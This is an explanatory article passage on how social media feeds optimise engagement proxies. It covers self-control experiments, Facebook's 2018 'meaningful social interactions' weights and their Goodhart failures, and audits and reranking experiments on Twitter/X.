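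A button for showing disinterest can shorten the horizon, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers the listener's payoff by 0.5 and the singer holds listeners twice as long as calm music does. The threshold falls from five steps to 3.5, because the listener can signal a preference without giving up the singer's songs entirely. If pressing the button were no nuisance at all, the threshold would still be three.

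Shirali assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and that users know what each item is worth to them. Real users have a harder task, and few of them use such controls, so buttons alone are unlikely to be enough.

### Experiments on people's phones

In 2020, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for self-control problems by offering people a way to restrict their own future use of apps (*Digital addiction*, 2026). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

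A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. The phone blocked an app once its limit was reached. 89% of the group set a limit, which people who already use their apps exactly as much as they want would have no need to do. Over 12 weeks, the group's use was 22 minutes a day, or 16%, lower than the control group's. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

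The experiment also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that use is partly a habit, which the two-selves model leaves out.

Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the 16%, which was measured. But the surveys contributed to the measured effect by guiding people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow,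 2025) found that only about 25% of players of an online game used voluntary limits.

Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion in value. People can use something more than they want to and still be better off than without it, like the user in the worked example of a feed when p is 0.5.

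Their data predate the spread of short videos. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied an American app that sells a drama in 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers unlock episodes with tokens, which are much cheaper in large packages. Someone who repeatedly buys the smallest package probably planned to stop soon each time. Bao infers from these purchases that paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51.

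Cautious viewers might also buy small packages to find out whether they like the story. Bao's 2026 slides for *Just One More Clip* test this explanation by calculating what people would have saved by buying the next size up. The small package was cheaper on average early in the series, but the larger one was cheaper between episodes 40 and 70, when viewers knew the story well. Over those three ten-episode stretches, the larger package would have saved an average of 20 cents, 30 cents and $2.62, with fewer than 100 observations in each stretch. These results are better evidence that people overwatch than of how much they overwatch.

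Bao argues that people keep scrolling because temptation lasts longer than a short clip. Suppose that each minute of video is worth 1 less than doing something else, but each of the next two minutes always seems worth 3 more than it is. A one-minute clip then seems worth 2, and when it ends, the next clip seems worth 2 as well, so the viewer keeps watching. A ten-minute video seems worth −4, so the viewer declines it. Bao estimates that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, according to the abstract of the paper's latest version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026).

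Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users foresee their own temptation. Under that assumption, a user's expected utility can't fall below zero, because anyone who expected to lose by opening the app would stay away. Bao assumes that viewers lack this foresight, and Bao's 2026 estimates put the average user's net benefit at −$0.25. Participants in the phone experiment consistently underestimated their future use, which suggests that people have partial foresight at best. Real users may therefore keep returning to a feed long after the user in the worked example would have quit, and an operator who relies on departures as a warning may get it late or not at all.

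The model's prediction about breaks has some support. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 84 people in which a live camera image, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen periodically interrupted short videos. The interruptions helped people stop of their own accord. Bao's simulations suggest that a five-minute break at each token purchase would improve the average user's outcome by $0.18 and cut the platform's profit per user from $5.32 to $4.61.

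*Disrupting Social Media Habits* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2025) reports a larger field experiment, with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, that placed the interruption before the session. Whenever they opened a social media app, some had to wait six seconds and others had to enter how long they planned to stay. Compared with a two-week baseline, the wait reduced daily use by 36% and the planning question by 31%, with no change in how satisfied the teenagers were with social media. A third group answered questions about their reasons and feelings every fifth time they opened an app. Their use barely changed, so the season is unlikely to explain the reductions in the other two groups.

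The wait cut the number of sessions by 59%, while the average session became 40% longer. In the two-selves model, the reflective self always decides whether to open the app, so a six-second delay should make little difference. The Danish result suggests that people often open apps on impulse too. Some of the lost sessions may have been deliberate, though, since a quick check for messages may not be worth a six-second wait.

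Time limits can also increase use. The Techno Sapiens newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a time limit spent longer on an app unless the limit was very low. Some of the tasks lasted only five minutes, so these experiments are weaker evidence about everyday use than the 12-week experiment, in which limits reduced use.

### Whether the reflective self should have the final say

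Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is open to question. Someone may plan an early night, stay up watching comedy and be glad of it the next day. People make plans without knowing what a feed will offer, and their plans may be stricter than how they want to live. In the phone experiment, about 42% of participants wanted no change in their phone use.

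The model also gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self gets from the extra items. Suppose this pleasure should count for 0.5 per item. In the worked feed with p = 0.8, the four unwanted items would then reduce the user's utility from 5 to 3, instead of to 1. The harm disappears only if the extra items are worth at least as much as whatever the user would otherwise be doing, such as sleeping, working or spending time with others.

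*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) does not choose between the selves. Its model separates an item's "enrichment" from its temptation, which affects users' choices regardless of enrichment. Enrichment can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or anything else users genuinely want. This makes the model more general, but a platform that applies it must still decide what to count as enrichment.

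People's own decisions provide some guidance. Setting a limit that will block an app has consequences, so it is harder to dismiss as vanity than a survey answer. Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for design features. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds of feature raise use, so engagement data can't distinguish them.

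This test still favours choices that people make in advance, and some of those will be mistaken. If people can override a limit after a short wait, they can still change their minds, while a passing temptation has time to fade. In the phone experiment, some participants could override a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not override it at all. Most of the limits built into phones let people override them at once, so they don't separate a real change of mind from a passing temptation.

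## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the app. The company wanted the feed to reward conversation between friends, which its researchers associated with well-being. Much of what outsiders know about the result comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to American authorities and that news organisations obtained in 2021.

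### Two reasons for the change

Facebook had already tried to measure interest by more than clicks and likes. Wang and Zhuo (2015), in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, explained that people often did not want to like or share posts that mattered to them. The company therefore also counted the time people spent on a post and, for videos, whether they turned on the sound or went to full screen. The next year it also asked a sample of users to rate posts from one to five stars by how much they wanted to see them. According to Facebook's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016), the feed then combined the chance that a user would want to see a post with the chance that they would like, comment on, click or share it.

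Facebook publicly justified the 2018 change with research on well-being. In *Hard Questions* (2017), Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke contrasted passive scrolling with active contact. In one experiment they describe, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. In another study, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially if they were talking to close friends.

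This is reasonable evidence that talking to friends improves well-being, but much weaker evidence that raising the number of comments on a feed does. The second study found that people had to interact one to one to benefit, and that broadcasting updates was not enough. If friendship produces both the comments and the well-being, a feed can increase comments without helping anyone, a problem known as causal Goodhart.

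Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over posts from Pages, the public accounts of publishers, businesses and other organisations.

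Facebook also had a business reason for the switch. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in the internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two reasons were compatible, since an app that makes people unhappy may lose them, but the business reason did not depend on whether the extra comments did users any good.

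### How the points worked

The team had little more than a month to set the weights. Metz writes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who responded than the type of response, and many saw little value in having their posts reshared. The team also studied experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts their authors went on to write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each type of response kept people posting.

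The researcher Jenna Burrell told Metz that Facebook's note on this work did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. People who said they valued comments were probably not thinking of insults.

Facebook called the new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. In early 2018 a like was worth 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives 15 points for an ordinary comment. "Significant" comments, with about five or more different words, earned 30, as did messages and reshares with that much text or a photo or video. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP to an event, but Hagey and Horwitz give 30 for an RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invite. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

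The points measured past interactions, while the feed's models predicted which posts would produce more of them. Suppose the models predict these responses to two invented posts, each shown to the same number of people. One is a woman's photograph of her first vegetable harvest, and the other is a local Page's demand that dog owners pay to use the park.

| Response | Points each | Harvest photograph | Dog post |
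|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| "Love" or "angry" reaction | 5 | 10 love | 40 angry |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Short comment | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Long comment | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| All responses | | 117 | 110 |
| Points before adjusting for closeness | | 285 | 1,320 |

The dog post gets fewer responses than the photograph but over four times as many points. If friends respond to the photograph and only strangers respond to the dog post, the multiplier cuts the dog post's total to 396, which is still higher than the photograph's. Comments account for 1,050 of the dog post's original 1,320 points. If every comment had counted for 5 points, the photograph would have won by 185 to 141 with the multiplier applied.

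### What Facebook's researchers found

The change helped the business at first. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

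One fault was that the system counted all comments as approval. In a December 2019 report quoted by CBS News, a Facebook researcher wrote that people who commented to complain about a post did not realise that the system would show them more posts like it. This is an example of regressional Goodhart, because comments are an imperfect sign of how much people want to see a post.

Publishers made the problem worse by adapting. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic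 and had its own interests to protect, but a Facebook researcher then found that links to its articles got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher found the same pattern after examining 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties described similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties might find it convenient to blame Facebook for their own tone, though the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

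This was adversarial Goodhart, and Facebook had encouraged it. Mosseri had warned that Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates* reports that the company told publishers it wanted news on Facebook to be a place where people could disagree. Facebook did demote "engagement bait", such as posts that ask for comments, but a post can draw comments without asking for them by starting an argument.

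Outside measurements are harder to interpret. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study of posts by local political parties in the United States. The researchers thought ranking changes might have doubled the shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones, but said the cause was difficult to establish.

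### Repairs and their cost

The angry reaction was the simplest thing to change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found the reaction was much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Its meaning was also ambiguous, because Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged people to use it to show dislike.

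Facebook lowered the value of all reactions from 5 points to 4 in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. It cut all reactions to 1.5 points in 2020, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

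Facebook probably gave up little with this repair, because angry reactions were so rare. People gave 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have added only about 2 billion points a week to the 118 billion from likes and "love" reactions. With "angry" at zero, "love" at 2 and the other weights unchanged, the invented dog post still beats the photograph by 336 points to 255, because most of its points come from comments.

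In the same revision, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments. People had been posting a lone full stop, worth as much as 15 likes, to push posts up the feed.

One part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank higher in someone's feed because strangers were likely to respond to it. In early tests, reducing the weight of downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

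Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to the memo she wrote after briefing Zuckerberg, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much the extension would have lowered MSI. But the condition made the problems hard to fix, because a change that prevents angry arguments will lower a measure that gives points for them.

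Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal announcement, explains that a fix limited to certain topics was inadequate because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The company planned to test three measures in those countries for a month, none of which depended on a post's subject. One slowed posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, another demoted posts at least two reshares from the original, and the third removed the downstream term for all content. Facebook would judge the results by inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by MSI and the number of sessions.

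Demotion had a separate flaw, an example of extremal Goodhart. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which worked when scores were in the hundreds, as they usually were. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so a post could have its score halved and still appear at the top of the feed. Live video could count for up to 600 times its normal weight. According to an internal document, this made several poor-quality videos spread very rapidly. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

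Later that year the company began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. A test from February 2018 suggests that abandoning ranking would have been worse. Social Media Today reports that a researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, who engaged much less and hid 50% more posts.

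Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that these had been growing for decades. Some evidence supports this. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists a study finding that reshares spread political news without detectably affecting people's beliefs or opinions. But Facebook's researchers had made the narrower criticism that the formula rewarded posts that were bad for the people reading them, and the company largely conceded this by later changing the weights.

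### YouTube's three objectives

YouTube has also replaced its objective more than once. Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* reports that in 2011 it optimised for clicks and views, which encouraged sensational titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, so that videos people opened and then abandoned would no longer do well. YouTube also gave a commercial reason. Households still watched several hours of television a day, and the company wanted to become a more important part of people's lives.

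Watch time reduced the reward for a misleading thumbnail, but it counts every minute equally, whether or not the viewer is glad to have watched. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. These signals can identify videos that hold people's attention but leave them dissatisfied. YouTube was still interested in time, and by 2019 it had new measures for total time on the site and "quality watch time".

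YouTube still describes its aim as satisfaction. Search Engine Journal reports that Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, said in 2025 that the company tries to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend as well as what they do. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* adds that YouTube weighs signals differently for different people and devices. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. YouTube also wants satisfied viewers because they come back, so it has less reason to worry about someone who returns more often than they would like.

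### What Facebook optimises now

Facebook's owner, now called Meta, publishes descriptions of its ranking systems. *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from friends, groups and Pages that a person follows. It gives the aim as showing people what they will find "most valuable and relevant", but says the models help select what people are most likely to engage with. For posts from accounts a person does not follow, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions of viewing time, likes, shares and screenshots.

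Short videos, called Reels, are even further from Zuckerberg's 2018 aim of getting people to watch less and talk more. Of the ten predictions in Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, six estimate how long someone will watch or whether they will keep watching, and two estimate how likely they are to hide the video or ask for less like it. When Facebook updated Reels in October 2025, it promoted a better way to save videos partly by citing increased watch time, according to Tubefilter (2025).

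Meta has also acknowledged that watch time and likes can miss what people care about. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from one to five how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and the ranking formula now includes its prediction.

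In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Satisfaction and engagement improved together, so Meta did not have to choose between them. Surveying users is better than guessing their interests from their behaviour, but they rate only one video at a time, so a viewer who meant to stop twenty minutes ago can truthfully give the current video five out of five.

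## An audit of Twitter's feed against what users said they wanted

Much of the evidence that Facebook's ranking disappointed its users came from the company's own staff. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's ranking from outside the company by asking people about the tweets it had chosen for them. The researchers *pre-registered* the audit, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

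### Two feeds for each person

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people for online tasks. All the participants said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This second list, the *chronological baseline*, shows roughly what each person would have seen from those accounts without ranking.

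On average the two lists shared 2.35 tweets, which left about 18 different ones to rate. The survey showed them in random order, so participants could not easily tell which list a tweet came from. For each tweet, they rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed and how much the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered it political, they also rated how far left or right it leaned, whether it attacked the opposite side, and how it changed their feelings about people on the left and right. For every tweet, they also said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

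People could take part up to four times over 17 days. After the team removed surveys that failed attention checks, 1,730 remained.

### What the ranking promoted

The table compares the ranked tweets with the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which here measures how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
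|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | No clear change |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Most tweets in both lists were fairly calm. On a scale from 0 to 4, tweet authors' average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The share of tweets that attacked the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, or 0.24 SD, and partisanship also rose by 0.24 SD. Non-political tweets counted as zero on these last two measures, so part of the increase could be because the ranking showed more political tweets. But that can't explain why the political tweets themselves were so much angrier.

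After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. They felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones. The reported p-values (0.02 and 0.005) imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.12 SD for all tweets and −0.31 to −0.05 SD for political tweets. The team tested 26 outcomes, so one or two could have looked significant by chance, but every significant result remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

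Participants wanted many more of the political tweets in both lists than they rejected. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological list, about the same as chronological tweets in general, and 0.47 in the ranked list. The ranking therefore chose political tweets that people wanted somewhat less, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform.

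### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the 18 or so tweets that person had rated. They kept the ten that scored highest on the question about wanting more, breaking ties at random. They had not pre-registered this analysis, and nobody used the resulting feed.

Tweets in the new list expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and contained fewer attacks. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in attacks came from removing those aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The new list did not significantly improve how readers felt about their opponents, compared with Twitter's ranking.

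A stated preference is therefore another proxy for what a user wants. A reader who says "yes" to an insult about the other party has truthfully reported a preference, but may not want a feed full of such insults. Like Meta's Reels survey, the audit asked about one item at a time, and a person can want each of ten tweets they agree with without wanting to lose every tweet they disagree with. In Kim and colleagues' study of young adults' news feeds, participants said they wanted politically diverse perspectives. The feeds they curated contained about as much material from the other side as a feed that maximised engagement, so ranking by stated preference does not always narrow what people see.

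The small pool of tweets may also have affected the result. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, and there may have been few polite tweets from political opponents to promote. Ties also mattered, because if someone says "yes" to 14 tweets, four of them are left out at random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without attacks, the list contained far fewer attacks and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. That version relies partly on the researchers' decision to count hostility against a tweet, as well as on what the reader asked for.

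### How well the audit represents Twitter

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. People aged 18 to 34 made up 53% of the audit's sample, compared with 33% of the survey's, and Democrats made up 56%, compared with 43%. The team also found the changes in partisanship, hostility and feelings about opponents when it analysed right-leaning participants separately, but there were only 188 of them.

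Most of the outcomes depend on participants' own judgements. Someone who dislikes a politician may see anger in a neutral tweet, and rating 18 tweets in half an hour is tiring. The language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it labelled the tweets' emotions and politics, which makes it less likely that misreading explains the findings, but it could not check how people felt or what they wanted. The survey also made people consider tweets they might have scrolled past.

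The audit captured single moments, so Milli and colleagues could not observe whether bad feelings about opponents lasted beyond the survey. It also took place in an unusual month. They cite a report, published three days after they began, that Twitter had built a special system to show people its owner Elon Musk's tweets first.

The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline. It shows only accounts the person follows, while the ranked feed also includes accounts they don't follow, so the audit cannot separate the effect of adding accounts from the effect of reordering tweets. People also find accounts to follow through the ranked feed, so past ranking has already partly shaped the baseline, and the comparison may understate the ranking's full effect.

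### Experiments that changed what people saw

A later experiment measured this influence on whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and paid them to stay on the assigned feed. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment.

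Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21). They started following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched.

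Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their political views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this was because people kept seeing accounts they had found through the ranked feed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

The ranked feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. Switching feeds in either direction had no detectable effect on well-being or on a combined measure of partisanship and *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. The audit had found that people felt worse about opponents immediately after reading, and the two results may differ because those feelings fade.

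They may also differ because a chronological feed still contains plenty of hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the amount of hostility more directly. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the following week, it moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

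People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In surveys placed in the feed, anger fell by 5.05 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and rose by 5.13 in the second. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

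In this experiment, moving posts down cut people's exposure to flagged posts by 91%. In the audit, the chronological list had only about a quarter fewer attacks than the ranked one. The two studies measured hostility differently, but the gap between these reductions could explain why Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party while Gauthier and colleagues did not.

One of their exploratory findings fits the audit less well. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that was also true in 2023, a ranking based on engagement would probably have promoted political posts, but not the most hostile ones over moderate ones. The flag covered several attitudes besides anger, though, so an angry post could attract replies without being flagged.

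Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) ran a longer test on X, Facebook and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Averaged across the alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. This is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. However, only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and the browser extension could not alter feeds on phones.

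People with altered feeds spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, but less time on Facebook and Reddit. X's ranking was therefore not the best available even for keeping people on the site. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent or other engagement. In a separate experiment with a feed built to resemble those of X and Meta, people enjoyed the platform as much as before, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

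Users of the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and their well-being did not change. Most of the decline came from two versions, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Adding news also reduced polarisation, by 0.044 SD. A version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, with no significant decline in experience. People can become less hostile to their opponents without liking their feed more, so measuring polarisation is not a substitute for measuring how much users value their feed.

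The experiments support the audit's finding that hostile posts make people angrier in the moment and colder towards their opponents. Their results differ on whether X's actual ranking, compared with chronological order, has a lasting effect on those feelings. None of them measured whether people wanted each post, as the audit did, so the evidence that people wanted the ranked political tweets less still comes mainly from the audit.

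### How X has changed since

All three experiments on X ended before its latest ranking changes. Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, a few weeks after the audit. In that code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to an analysis cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). In the weights X published in 2026, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If the models' predictions had stayed the same, posts that provoke arguments would now have less of an advantage over posts that people merely like.

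X has also changed its models since the audit. In 2025 it added its language model, Grok, to moderation, labelling and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code and found 13 places where the working system depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the version X released in January 2026 uses a model adapted from Grok and still ranks posts by predicted engagement. The audit's criticism of that objective therefore still applies, but the effects it measured may now differ in size.

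The chronological baseline has also become less typical of what people see. Social Media Today reports that Grok now ranks the "Following" feed too, unless the user chooses chronological order, and that the app opens on "For You" even for people who last used "Following".

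## Ranking feeds by measured value instead of engagement

Milli and colleagues could rank tweets by stated preference in their audit of Twitter because paid participants had rated every one. A platform can't ask its users for that many ratings, so it has to estimate user value from less evidence.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) treat value much as psychologists treat intelligence or depression, as a hidden variable that affects what people do but that nobody observes directly. In their model a user either values a recommendation or doesn't. The recommender's objective is the probability that the user values the item, given everything the user did with it.

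Designers can infer a hidden variable from behaviour only if they already know what at least one behaviour means. They therefore choose an *anchor*, a signal whose meaning they are willing to assume. Twitter used the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on something they value. Few people press it, so it would be a poor objective by itself, but it helps designers estimate how well more common signals indicate value.

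Suppose designers assume that users value half of all notifications, and that users press "See less often" on 5% of all notifications, but only on ones they don't value. Users then press the button on one in ten of the notifications they don't value. The designers can therefore multiply the presses that accompany any other behaviour by ten to estimate how many unvalued notifications accompany it.

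| Behaviour | Notifications | "See less often" presses | Estimated number not valued | Probability of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1,000 | 40 | 400 | 0.60 |
| Retweet | 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 0.95 |

A retweet is much stronger evidence of value than a click, and the designers did not have to set either weight by hand. If they had assumed that users value three-quarters of notifications, the probabilities would be 0.80 for a click and 0.975 for a retweet, but the order would be the same.

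The multiplication is valid only if dissatisfied people are equally likely to press the button whatever else they did. This was not true on Twitter, where people often opened a notification to see what it was before rejecting it. When the model ignored this, a click lowered the probability of value from 0.5 to 0.32. When the model accounted for it, the probability rose to 0.65 after a click, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply, and was higher still after a retweet.

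Unlike a plain weighted sum, the model could also learn that the effect of one signal depends on another. A long stay in the app meant a 0.91 probability of value if the user had come in through the notification, but only 0.64 if the user had clicked it while already in the app.

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notifications sent to millions of users, and judged it by whether its ordering of the behaviours looked sensible. They reported no engagement results because they considered engagement the wrong test for a measure meant to differ from it. That reasoning is consistent, but it leaves no evidence that the model made anyone better off. The estimates also depend on the crude assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random.

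There is better evidence that negative signals are useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms and collects related public evidence. It cites a 2022 Facebook analysis of a model that predicted dislike from signals such as the "X" in the corner of a post. Adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised by 3.3% the share of posts that users called worth their time, and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

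The choice of anchor also determines what counts as value. Milli and colleagues distrust replies partly because people may reply in anger, yet their model gives a reply a score of 0.93, perhaps because people who enjoy an argument seldom press the button to see fewer such posts. Someone watching their fortieth good video has no reason to press it either. Users can also abuse negative signals by reporting or hiding posts they want to suppress, and some platforms limit how much these signals count.

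A positive anchor would have its own problems. Twitter users sometimes marked a tweet as a favourite to save it for later or to end a conversation, and Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it.

### Giving users a chance to show what they value

The hidden-variable model estimates whether a user values an item, but not how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows how large a platform's loss can be when it ignores how much users value each item.

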